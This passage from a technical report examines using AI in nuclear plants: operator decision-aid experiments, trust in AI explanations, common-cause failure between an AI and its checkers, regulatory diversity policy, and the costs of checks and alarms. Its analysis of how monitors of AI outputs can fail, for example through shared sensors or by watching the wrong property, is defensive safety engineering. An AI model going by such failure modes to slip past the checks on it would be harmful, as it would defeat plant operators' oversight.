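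Finally, operators need a procedure for when they and the AI disagree. Adelard considers an AI that independently checks an operator's decisions and raises an alert when it reaches a different conclusion. Adelard expects the operator to make the final decision, because nobody can yet demonstrate that the AI is reliable enough to make it. The procedure could name a safe action to take in the meantime, the instruments to consult and a deadline for deciding. It should also protect operators who reject the AI's advice for good reason, because following it may otherwise seem safer for their careers.

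### Experiments with decision aids

Lee and Seong, researchers in South Korea, tested whether computer aids reduce mistakes in a simulated control room. *Experimental Approach to Effect Estimation of Decision Support Systems*, their paper for the Korean Nuclear Society's spring 2007 meeting, describes tests with 17 graduate students, each with more than three years of nuclear engineering experience. The students had to identify accidents such as a broken coolant pipe, a ruptured steam generator tube and a broken steam line. For some accidents they then followed a simplified emergency procedure.

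The students used four aids. One listed alarms with their times, and another suggested possible faults, each with a certainty value and the symptoms to expect. The third, a computerised procedure, helped them keep track of their steps. The fourth warned them when they tried an action outside the procedures, but they could still carry it out.

| Type of error | Without the relevant aid | With it |
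|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis, in 8 events | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Omitted step, in 16 steps | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Misjudged condition, in 16 steps | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Wrong action, in 9 actions | 0.29 | 0.06 |

The figures are averages per student. The lower diagnosis figure comes from using the alarm and fault aids together. Lee and Seong estimate that all four aids reduced the overall probability of failure from about 21 to 8 per cent. The tube rupture required students to handle more information than the broken coolant pipe did, and the aids reduced workload more for the rupture.

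These are encouraging results from a small test. If all 17 students took part in each condition, the averages imply that wrong actions fell from about five to one across the group. The simulator had only 20 indicators, and Lee and Seong acknowledge that the scenarios were relatively straightforward. They report no condition in which an aid gave wrong advice, so the experiment does not show whether students would have rejected it. Their later paper, *Experimental Investigation into the Effects of Decision Support Systems on Operator Performance* (2009), also found fewer errors and lower workload, most clearly in complex situations.

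Tests with licensed operators complicate the usual warning about automation. Human-factors researchers had pooled earlier studies and found a trade-off they call the lumberjack effect, a name suggesting that a taller tree falls harder. More automation helped people in routine work, but they understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this prediction with licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, and the expected harm to their performance after a failure did not appear. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists experiments on operators and automation going back to 1997 at the Halden programme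 in Norway, where Skraaning worked.

The 2020 result is a good reason not to assume that findings from simple laboratory tasks apply to trained crews, but it does not show that the trade-off never occurs in a control room. Critics questioned how the experiment measured awareness and whether it had enough statistical power to detect the effect. The experiment also tested automation that carried out procedures, not a learned model that offers a plausible but mistaken diagnosis.

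Newer experiments study AI advice in the control room, but some do not measure how operators weigh it. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) recorded heart rate, skin response and pupil size in 41 participants to study the physiological effects of AI decision support. Such measurements can indicate strain, but a calm operator may still accept a wrong answer. *Let people fail!* (2024) describes an experiment in which people with no knowledge of nuclear plants learned to run a simplified one with an explainable AI adviser. Results from novices cannot show how a licensed crew would weigh advice against its own training.

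None of the nuclear results described here measures how often licensed operators accept wrong advice from a learned model. An owner could measure this by giving crews mostly sound advice in a simulator and inserting a few believable errors. The test would need many trials, because if 20 crews each faced one error and all rejected it, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

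### Do explanations help?

Evidence from outside the nuclear industry suggests that people only partly distinguish good AI advice from bad. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. They switched to the AI's answer 48 per cent of the time when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong.

The effect of an explanation depended on its form and on the reader's experience with AI. When the AI was wrong, text explanations misled participants without AI experience in 73 per cent of cases and those with experience in 37 per cent. Bar charts misled experienced participants in 59 per cent of cases. An explanation that helps one group can therefore make another too trusting, so a plant would need to test explanations on its own operators.

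The wider evidence on showing users how an automated aid works is also mixed. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, reviewed tests of a prominent design model, most of them in military settings. Task performance improved as predicted in some tests but not in others. The effects on workload were mostly weak, and there was little evidence of better situation awareness. Skraaning and colleagues judged it too early to treat the model as validated.

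### The case for advice, and the main objection

The main advantage of an advisory system is early warning. *Computerized operator support systems to aid decision making* (2015) argues that a fault detected early would usually be straightforward to correct, because operators would have ample time. It proposes systems that help operators detect and diagnose faults but leave the operators in control. An alert at 84 °C that leads an engineer to a worn bearing could prevent a pump failure and the reactor trip that might follow.

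An AI that only advises staff can also be useful at a level of accuracy that would be unacceptable in a controller. One of the waste projects in the ONR trial would use video of falling sludge to estimate how runny it is and advise qualified staff, who would make the final decision, how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary target is to characterise at least two of every three drops correctly. A system that filled the containers by itself would need much stronger evidence.

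An owner can gather some of that evidence while the AI is only advising. ONR suggests starting with strict controls, some of which could be relaxed once experience shows they are unnecessary. The experience is useful only if staff find out whether each answer was right. If operators reduce a pump's load after every alert and the bearing never fails, the alerts may have prevented failures, or they may all have been false. To find out, someone has to inspect the bearings, including some for which the AI raised no alert. Even then, years of correct advice about common faults are little evidence that the AI would be right in a rare accident.

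The main objection is that the AI's advice shapes the judgement that is supposed to check it. An engineer who reads "bearing wear" before examining the data may look for signs of wear and overlook a blocked oil pipe. Asking engineers to record their own diagnosis first gives them a fair chance to think independently and lets the owner see how often they change their minds. It does not remove the problem, because participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* also answered first and still switched to many wrong suggestions.

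The AI Now Institute's criticism is only indirectly relevant here. Khlaaf and Guerra's report for the institute is about licensing, and Khlaaf's objection to the US Department of Energy's strategy was about a move away from human oversight. Advisory use leaves the decision to a person, but that person provides real oversight only if they can reject the advice and sometimes do. An owner could therefore track separately how often operators reject correct and incorrect advice, because an overall acceptance rate of 98 per cent could mean either that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

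## Whether the layers fail independently

An operator, a fixed limit and a physics model can each catch some of an AI system's mistakes, but not all. The plant is in danger when the AI is wrong and the layer behind it fails at the same time. Multiplying the two failure rates gives the chance of this only if the failures are independent. In practice the failures tend to coincide, so the chance of both is usually higher than the product.

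### The arithmetic of two layers

All the figures in this example are invented. An AI system diagnoses faults in a reactor's cooling system, and each fault counts as one demand. The AI is dangerously wrong on 1 demand in 100. A checker examines every diagnosis and fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both happen together on

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

of demands. But if both layers rely on one thermometer, which sticks on 1 demand in 2,000 and defeats them both, the joint failure rate is about 1 in 2,000. That is some fifty times worse.

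Testing the AI and the checker separately would not reveal the problem, because in a million demands the AI is still wrong 10,000 times and the checker still fails 1,000 times. But they now fail together about 500 times, so the checker misses about 5 per cent of the AI's dangerous errors instead of 0.1 per cent.

| Arrangement | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10 |
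| Shared thermometer | 505 |
| Shared thermometer, AI's other errors halved | 502 |
| Shared thermometer, checker's other failures halved | 502 |
| Shared thermometer that sticks half as often | 255 |

Giving the checker its own thermometer would help far more than buying a better AI or a better checker, either of which would add almost nothing.

Shared causes limit conventional equipment in the same way. Reliability engineers often allow for them with a beta factor, the fraction of a channel's failures that affect all the channels at once. If the four channels of a protection system each fail on 1 demand in 100 and the beta factor is 5 per cent, the two-out-of-four vote fails on about 0.05 × 0.01 of demands, or 1 in 2,000. If the channels failed independently, it would fail on about 4 in a million. Engineers can estimate beta factors for pumps and valves from maintenance records. They have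 no comparable record for AI because, as CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC noted in 2024, the industry has little experience of using it for safety.

### What an AI and its checker can share

A thermometer is only one of the things that can link two layers.

| What they share | How one fault defeats both | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A drifting flow meter gives the same wrong flow to the AI and to a heat balance | Give the checker its own instruments |
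| Simulator | An error in the physics enters the AI's training data and the calculation that checks its answers | Check against another program or plant measurements |
| Requirements | Engineers miscalculate a safe temperature, train the AI to respect it and write the same number into the rule | Have another team derive the checker's limit |
| Software | A program that collects readings for both layers freezes and keeps sending old values | Wire the checker's sensors to it directly |
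| Staff | A technician calibrates every thermometer with the same faulty instrument | Use different people and reference instruments |

Some shared dependencies between layers are easy to overlook. Two thermometers from different makers may have the same power supply, and two programs may use the same table of steam properties. Even a vigilant operator relies on the same sensors as the AI when reading its inputs on the same screen.

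A second AI may also be an unreliable check on the first. Grosvenor and colleagues point out that when one language model reviews another's work, the two often share a training lineage and blind spots.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this problem long before they had to check AI. In N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates to 1978, several people or teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter accepts the majority answer. The method borrows from hardware, where duplicate parts wear out at different times. Software faults, however, are present from the start and cause a failure whenever the program receives a particular input. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* therefore cautions that the benefit seen in hardware does not automatically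 carry over to software.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile.

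The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. They accepted each program only after it had passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

The 27 programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

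Some pairs were much more closely linked than that average. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all of the same cases. The Irvine program failed only 936 times in a million, so if the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same case.

Several programmers made the same mistakes. For example, more than one tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first failed every time the second did. The most experienced real-time programmer also made several mistakes that appeared in other programs.

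Programs with the same mistake do not always fail together, though. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but the failures coincided on only eight cases.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not apply to other tasks, and the programs they tested were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misrepresented what the two had done and said. They had claimed only that the method's reliability may be lower than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that the method never works.

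Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, also conclude that using different designs can improve reliability considerably on average. They note that Airbus flight controls with diverse software had built up enormous operating experience with apparently no critical failure. But engineers lack a way to tell how much diversity improves the reliability of a particular pair of programs.

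Some developers had proposed testing two programs against each other and treating every agreement as correct, which saves working out the right answers. Knight and Leveson point out that this relies on the programs not making the same mistakes. Scoring an AI by how often it agrees with its checker would have the same problem, because errors shared by the AI and the checker would count as successes.

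According to Shape of Code, interest in N-version programming has returned because large language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program. But if one model writes them all, the versions may reflect the same misunderstandings. The owner would have to measure how often they fail together, as Knight and Leveson did.

### Why hard inputs make errors coincide

Programs can fail together even when their authors share nothing but the task, because some inputs are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee described this mathematically in 1985, and Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended their model in 1989. The model gives each demand x a difficulty θ(x), which is the probability that a program developed in a certain way will fail on it. For two programs A and B with average failure probabilities p_A and p_B,

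P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance of the two difficulties. If the demands that are hard for one program also tend to be hard for the other, the covariance is positive, and the probability that both programs fail is larger than the product of their separate failure probabilities.

In an invented example, 1 demand in 100 is hard. Each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard demands and never on the rest, so each fails on 1 demand in 1,000 overall. The table shows how often they fail together.

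| Which demands are hard | Both programs fail |
|---|---|
| The same ones for both programs | 1 in 10,000 |
| Unrelated for the two programs | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Never the same ones | Never |

In the first row, the programs fail together a hundred times as often as independence would predict, even though they share no sensors or code. In the last row, they fail together less often than independence would predict. Eckhardt and Lee's model cannot produce this result because it assumes that the same demands are hard for every version. Littlewood and Miller's model allows for programs developed by different methods, which may be prone to fail on different demands.

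Rare accidents are likely to be the hard cases for a learned model and for any second network trained on the same data. A check based on the conservation of energy does not depend on how often an accident has happened before, so its hard cases may be different. But some conditions, such as violent boiling of the coolant, are hard for both, because instruments become less reliable, physics models depend on uncertain correlations, and the AI has few real examples to learn from.

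Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers typically do not know the covariance and cannot easily estimate it. Engineers could instead try to measure the joint failure rate directly, but they would need about 300,000 demands without a joint failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the still lower failure rates expected of life-critical software, and that engineers should not treat independence as an axiom either.

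### A checker simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance for certain pairs of systems. Their work grew out of Sizewell B, a British pressurised water reactor with two protection systems, either of which can trip it. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults, so its target was to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so engineers might plausibly claim that it has no design faults.

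Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters to safety, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The proof has four steps:

1. If the simple channel is perfect, the pair cannot fail. A joint failure therefore requires the complex channel to fail and the simple one to be imperfect.
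2. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect simple channel, which is that it fails every time the complex one does.
3. Whether the simple channel has a flaw is a fixed fact about its design. It does not change from one demand to the next, so it gives no information about whether the complex channel will fail on this one.
4. The two events are therefore independent, and multiplying their probabilities gives an upper limit.

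This resembles the multiplication in the thermometer example, but here p_B is the probability that the checker is imperfect, not the rate at which it fails. A checker that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 has a weakness, which may show up on the same demands where the AI fails. If a checker instead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, it probably has no weakness, and the formula already assumes that it is useless if it has one.

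The proof treats p_A and p_B as known, but in practice assessors have to estimate them, and a doubt about one may affect the other. If the complex channel fails a test, for instance, the assessors may suspect that the safety requirements behind both channels are wrong. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts, along with shared equipment, into a separate probability C. They assume that both channels fail if the shared problem exists:

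P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

Their example uses 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for p_A and 1 in 100 for p_B. The result is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. If p_A and p_B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. At the time, UK nuclear guidance recommended against claiming a probability below 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults. In the thermometer example, C would be at least 1 in 2,000, and improving the checker's logic could not bring the total below that.

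The two channels also need different kinds of evidence. Realistic random testing can support a p_A as low as about 1 in 10,000. Engineers base p_B on channel B's simplicity and on mathematical proof that its program meets the safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby think values of p_B from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 are credible, but they admit that nobody has experience assessing such a probability. A single failure in final testing disproves the claim that channel B is perfect.

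This argument suits some checks in a nuclear plant much better than others. A check that caps a pump's speed could plausibly be perfect, as could the short decision logic that hands control to a fallback. Perfection is not plausible for a learned monitor for unfamiliar inputs, or for a reactor simulator, which is complex and uses approximate equations. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues note that the simple product applies only in special cases where one channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect. They extend the approach to "quasi-perfect" channels, which may have faults but would almost never fail.

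Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby take a similar approach to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They argue that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of any component that safety depends on, and that this is not feasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, some of them conventional and highly assured. But a guard may itself need AI to perceive its surroundings, as when a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles. This is less of a problem in a reactor, where instruments measure temperature and pressure directly, but it affects systems that interpret camera images or radiographs.

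### When a perfect monitor watches the wrong thing

The product formula suits equipment that acts on demand. An AI controller acts all the time, so Littlewood and Rushby give another formula for a complex system with a simple monitor:

rate of undetected unsafe behaviour ≤ M + F × p_B

Here F is how often the controller makes an unsafe move, p_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures caused by anything the controller and monitor share. If a controller made one unsafe move a year and p_B were 1 in 1,000, the second term would be one undetected unsafe move in 1,000 years.

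Even a monitor with no faults protects only against what its designers built it to detect. Littlewood and Rushby illustrate this with two aircraft incidents. In one, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe in February 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever was judged healthier. The selected computer produced the right commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. The control system and the alarm both failed because they relied on the same mistaken criterion for a healthy computer.

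In the other incident, in May 1997, an Airbus A300 stalled repeatedly and rolled violently. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as evidence of faulty data. The rolls were real, but the monitor, working as designed, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

A plausibility check at a nuclear plant could make the same mistake. If it discards any temperature far above the normal range, it may hide the first signs of a severe accident from the AI and the operators. Littlewood and Rushby recommend that monitors check properties taken from the safety case. On the A340, such a monitor would have checked how fuel was distributed among the tanks and raised the alarm much earlier. A reactor monitor could similarly check the margin to a fuel temperature limit instead of whether the AI's software is running normally.

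### How US regulators analyse common-cause failure

Digital protection systems usually run the same software in every channel. Grosvenor and colleagues, citing a 2026 work by Liu and Ma, report that operating experience suggests the main common-cause concern in digital control is software faults shared by identical copies.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a policy on this since 1993. It has four parts:

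1. The applicant examines the digital system for weaknesses that could disable several channels or layers at once.
2. For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, the applicant assumes that a common-cause failure happens too, and calculates the outcome with realistic assumptions.
3. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs another means of protection that the same fault is unlikely to affect. This may work in a different way, and it need not be safety-related if its quality is high enough.
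4. The control room must have displays and manual controls for the critical safety functions that do not depend on the digital safety system.

In 2023 the commissioners widened the policy so that applicants can also use risk estimates to justify how they deal with a common-cause failure.

A 1994 method that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory prepared for the NRC lists six kinds of diversity. The table applies them to a hypothetical AI that controls reactor power and has a conventional system as backup.

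| Kind of diversity | AI controller | Conventional backup |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The supplier's data scientists | A separate team of control engineers |
| Design | A learned model | Fixed limits |
| Software | Its own code for reading instruments | Different code, or none |
| Functional | Moves the control rods | Injects boron |
| Signal | Neutron flux | Coolant temperature |
| Equipment | A graphics processor | Hard-wired relays |

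Two layers can be diverse in one way and identical in another. For example, a learned model and a physics model have completely different designs, but they have no signal diversity if they use the same sensors. The number of differences therefore matters less than whether those differences protect against the faults that could plausibly affect both layers.

The second step of the policy is especially useful for AI because it lets engineers assume that a component has failed without knowing how likely the failure is. An owner could assume that the AI gives its most harmful output during each accident, then calculate whether the other layers still protect the plant. The analysis would have to cover misleading advice as well as missing advice, because an operator who receives a confident wrong diagnosis may be worse off than one who receives none.

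The NRC's guidance also lets applicants rule out a common-cause software failure in a device so simple that they can test every combination of inputs and every sequence of internal states. A small logic device may qualify, but a neural network will not because it has far too many possible inputs to test.

If several reactors use the same AI model, the owner could install each retrained version at one reactor first, so staff might find a new fault before it reaches the others.

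### Why nobody can put a number on AI failure

All these formulas need a failure probability for the AI, but the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC found in 2024 that no method existed to quantify it.

If an AI model passes 299 random tests without an error, statistics give 95 per cent confidence that it fails on less than 1 demand in 100, but only if the testing meets two conditions set by Littlewood and Rushby. The test cases must occur with the same probabilities as in real operation, and there must be a sound way to tell whether each answer is right.

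Developers often split one set of data into training and test sets, and Adelard points out that this cannot reveal a gap that affects both. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, which suggests a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If 1 in 100 real demands is of a kind missing from the data, and the model gets half of those wrong, its true failure rate is at least 1 in 200.

Judging the answers is also slow. A conventional program can often generate test cases and mark them automatically, but Adelard expects that a person will have to review most tests of an AI, because AI does work that people used to do.

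Waiting for evidence from operation would take too long. A plant that had two relevant faults a year would need about 150 years to collect 299 demands, and each retraining would restart the count.

Adelard's report gives little sign that the position had changed by March 2026. It says that the difficulty of specifying the right behaviour, combined with the limits on testing, is effectively insurmountable with current technology for all but the simplest applications. Those exceptions could include a small model with a few well-understood inputs, which engineers may be able to test thoroughly. The report calls for research into other ways to assure AI.

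For everything else, a cautious owner would assume that the AI always fails, which means setting p_A to 1. Littlewood and Rushby's limit then becomes

C + (1 − C) × p_B

With C at 1 in 100,000 and p_B at 1 in 1,000, the pair could fail on about 1 demand in 1,000. If the owner could show that the AI fails on only 1 demand in 100, the figure would fall to 2 in 100,000, about fifty times lower. Without that evidence, the AI may well make the plant safer, but the owner cannot count that improvement towards the safety target, which the conventional layer must meet alone.

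## What the checks cost and how designers set them

An owner who cannot count an AI system's reliability towards the safety target has to justify the system by its other benefits, such as lower running costs or earlier repairs. Checks reduce those benefits because they can block good advice, raise false alarms, delay answers and add maintenance work. Designers therefore have to weigh each check's drawbacks against the protection it gives.

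### The benefit lost through tight limits

In this invented example, a cooling-water pump uses 5 megawatts (MW) of electricity at full speed, and an AI system slows it when the plant needs less water. A pump's power use is roughly proportional to the cube of its speed, so at 80 per cent speed it needs about 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of its full power.

| Lowest speed allowed | Largest saving | What the owner has to show |
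|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.7 MW | A small change from normal running is safe |
| 80% | 2.4 MW | The flow is enough even when the river is at its warmest |
| 60% | 3.9 MW | A separate device always blocks low speeds when the river is too warm |

The tightest limit is the easiest to justify, but it gives up more than 80 per cent of the largest possible saving. The severe-accident screen that Jeong and colleagues tested had a similar drawback, because it sent most scenarios back to the slow simulator.

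A narrow range may also mean that the plant doesn't need AI. If every speed down to 80 per cent is safe and a slower pump always saves money, operators can set the pump to 80 per cent and leave it there. AI is useful only if the best speed keeps changing, for example because less cooling water also reduces the turbine's output. Adelard considers optimisation well suited to fixed limits, but doubts that an owner could justify an AI with only a marginal benefit on some inputs, particularly if the AI brings new hazards.

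### When a conventional method should do the job

If a conventional algorithm can compute the right decision for every input, Adelard expects that algorithm to be the better choice. An owner who replaced it with AI would struggle to show that the change kept risks as low as reasonably practicable.

*Enhancing Nuclear Reactor Core Simulation through Data-Based Surrogate Models* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2025) tested two learned substitutes for a conventional simulation of a reactor core. The work supports a system from the French reactor builder Framatome that helps operators plan power changes to follow electricity demand. One of the substitutes, built from decision trees, predicted the core's behaviour over 24 hours. It took about as long as the conventional solver, and its errors built up over the day, so these results give no reason to prefer it.

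The other substitute, a neural network, predicted 24 hours of neutron flux in 3.8 milliseconds, while the conventional solver took about 5 seconds. An operator testing a single plan can easily wait 5 seconds for the solver's more accurate answer. The network's speed matters when a computer has to compare many plans, because a thousand plans would take the solver about 83 minutes and the network about 4 seconds.

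### Answers that are hard to find but easy to verify

The case for AI is stronger in the exception that Adelard allows, where a conventional program can check an answer but would take too long to find one. Suppose a plan for the day uses one of three control rod settings each hour. There are 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, possible plans, and testing them all at 5 seconds each would take about 45,000 years. Conventional optimisers avoid trying every plan, but they may still need many simulations.

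Suppose only one in ten of an AI's proposed plans is good. If the plans succeed or fail independently, 44 of them give a 99 per cent chance of at least one good plan, and the solver can test all 44 in under four minutes.

More proposals also give the check more chances to pass a bad plan. If it passes 1 bad plan in 1,000, there is a 4 per cent chance that at least one of the 40 or so bad plans in this batch will get through. Choosing the plan with the highest score can make this worse, because an error in the physics model may be the reason for the high score.

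Beja-Battais and colleagues suggest giving the network's plan to a trusted optimiser as a starting point. The optimiser would improve the plan and produce the final version, so a poor starting plan would mainly make the optimiser take longer. They leave using their models in an optimiser to future work.

### How many alarms are real

The figures in this example are invented. A check compares an AI's estimate of reactor power with a physics estimate once a minute, or 525,600 times a year. It wrongly rejects 1 sound estimate in 10,000, which produces about 53 false alarms a year. The AI's estimate is wrong once in 100,000 checks, or about five times a year, and the check detects 95 per cent of these errors. Of the roughly 58 alarms a year, about 5, or 9 per cent, are real.

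Designers can change this share by moving the threshold. For the table, we assume that the alarm sounds only when the AI's estimate is too low by more than the threshold, that the differences follow a normal distribution, and that a wrong answer shifts them by 5.36 combined standard deviations.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Sound estimates rejected | False alarms a year | Real alarms a year | Share that are real | Errors missed in ten years |
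|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 526 | 5.2 | 1% | 0.6 |
| 3.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 53 | 5.0 | 9% | 2.6 |
| 4.3 | 1 in 100,000 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 46% | 7.1 |
| 4.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 88% | 14 |

Lowering the threshold from 4.8 to 4.3 adds about 7 false alarms for each extra error caught. Lowering it further to 3.7 adds about 105 per extra error, and going from there to 3.1 adds about 2,300. If an engineer spends half an hour on each false alarm, that last step takes more than 1,000 hours of work per extra error. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm an error could do and on whether staff would still take the alarms seriously.

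Designers also need evidence for the rates. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the check rejects fewer than 1 sound estimate in 10,000, they need about 30,000 independent checks without a false alarm. A plant that checks once a minute makes that many in three weeks, but readings a minute apart are not independent, so the test would take longer.

The detection rate is much harder to establish. To show with the same confidence that the check catches at least 95 per cent of wrong estimates, engineers would need to see it catch 59 out of 59. With five errors a year, that would take almost 12 years. Engineers can insert artificial errors to get an answer sooner, but only of the kinds they have thought of.

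Frequent checks need especially low false alarm rates. Theos and colleagues give an example in which the anomaly detector in the digital twin of PUR-1, Purdue University's teaching reactor, has a 5 per cent false alarm probability. At one check a second, the detector would raise 4,320 false alarms a day on a healthy reactor. The researchers propose counting alarms over time to separate lasting faults from brief changes, which reduces false alarms but delays the response to a real fault.

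### Why a false alarm should rarely stop the reactor

If each of the 53 false alarms in the example tripped the reactor, a plant that normally trips once every two years would trip more than a hundred times as often. At two days per shutdown, it would lose over three months of output a year.

Needless shutdowns also carry risks. Each one changes temperatures and pressures quickly, and the plant then depends on its systems for removing decay heat. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC say that avoiding undue stress on reactor protection systems is a key safety principle.

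Even the highest threshold in the table would cause one needless trip every two years, which would double the plant's trip rate. It is better for the check to raise an alarm or hand control to a fallback, and to leave the trip to the protection system.

Some plants already separate a conventional monitor from the protection system in this way. The Core Operating Limit Supervisory System (COLSS) calculates how close the reactor core is to its operating limits and alerts operators, while a separate protection system trips the reactor. According to the NRC, COLSS is not required for plant safety because it does not directly start any safety function in an accident.

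COLSS still supports safety indirectly, by helping operators keep the plant within its operating limits. The protection system's trip settings assume that an accident starts from conditions within those limits. An AI in the same role would need a similar analysis, because a falsely reassuring display could let the plant drift outside them.

### Fast models and detailed ones

A physics check may have to give up accuracy to produce an answer in time. Published tests show how much speed designers can gain.

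| System | Slower model | Faster model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron flux in PUR-1 | About 2 hours on a computing cluster | Less than 1 second | Average difference from measurements of 6.75% for the slower model and 17.81% for the faster one |
| Simulated reactor core over 24 hours | About 5 seconds | 0.0038 seconds | Some loss, which the researchers call reasonable |
| Electrically heated test loop | Runs at the same speed as the loop | 5.75 minutes of operation in 0.57 seconds | Electrical output 42% too low in one test of the faster model |

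The fast PUR-1 model is a neural network trained on about 2,500 simulations. Its predictions differed from the simulator's by an average of 3.62 per cent across the core, and by up to 70 per cent near the control rods and in other places with little neutron flux. They differed from measurements by 17.81 per cent. The measurements came only from gold foils at the edge of the core, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 3.62 per cent average. Even so, a test against the simulator alone would have made the network look much more accurate.

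Over a full operating cycle, the twin's power predictions differed from the measured power by 9.2 per cent on average. This meets the project's target of 90 per cent accuracy, but the twin would be far too imprecise to show that an AI's power estimate was 2 per cent too low.

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes the test loop, which uses electric heaters in place of a reactor. Its physics model predicted temperatures with an average error of 1.2 °C and could run in real time. The faster learned version had an average error of 3.15 °C in the test shown in the table, and consistently predicted temperatures that were too low. This bias reduces the safety margin for a limit on overheating, because the loop would be hotter than predicted, although the paper calls the bias conservative and says it improves safety margins.

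Lim and colleagues found that the detailed model of their salt-cooled reactor took longer to run when power changed often and sharply. A check that used such a model would be slowest during rapid changes in the plant, so designers have to plan for the longest run time rather than the average. Lim and colleagues used the detailed model only to generate data in advance and relied on faster learned models while the simulated plant was running.

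Slower models can still be useful for quantities that change slowly. The twin calculates temperatures in the PUR-1 pool with a physics simulation that takes about 100 seconds. When the simulation finishes, the operator learns what has happened since it started and what to expect over the next 100 seconds. If someone moves a control rod in the meantime, the simulation has to start again.

Communication and display also add delays. PUR-1's digital twin has to finish each cycle within one second, and encrypted communication takes 390 milliseconds of that. The neural network could always calculate the neutron flux in the remaining time, but the computer sometimes took too long to draw it in three dimensions. An automatic check could use the numbers without waiting for the picture, but an operator might see the picture late.

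Designers can also use a fast model to narrow the options and a detailed one for the final check. At the run times reported by Beja-Battais and colleagues, a network could compare 1,000 plans in about 4 seconds, and the conventional solver could test the best ten in another 50 seconds. No plan would be approved on the network's results alone, although an error in those results could eliminate a good plan.

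### Two models to maintain

An owner who checks an AI against a physics model has to validate both and keep them up to date. Replacing a pump, for example, may require new settings in the physics model and new tests of the AI. The three regulators expect AI to need more frequent maintenance than other software because of data drift and rapid changes in AI tools.

Retraining adds the most work, because the owner has to validate the whole model again. Suppose an owner retrains a model every 18 months, and each time a person spends ten minutes reviewing each of 3,000 test cases. Each review takes 500 hours, and six reviews in ten years take 3,000 hours. If the physics check also relies on a learned model, that model needs its own tests.

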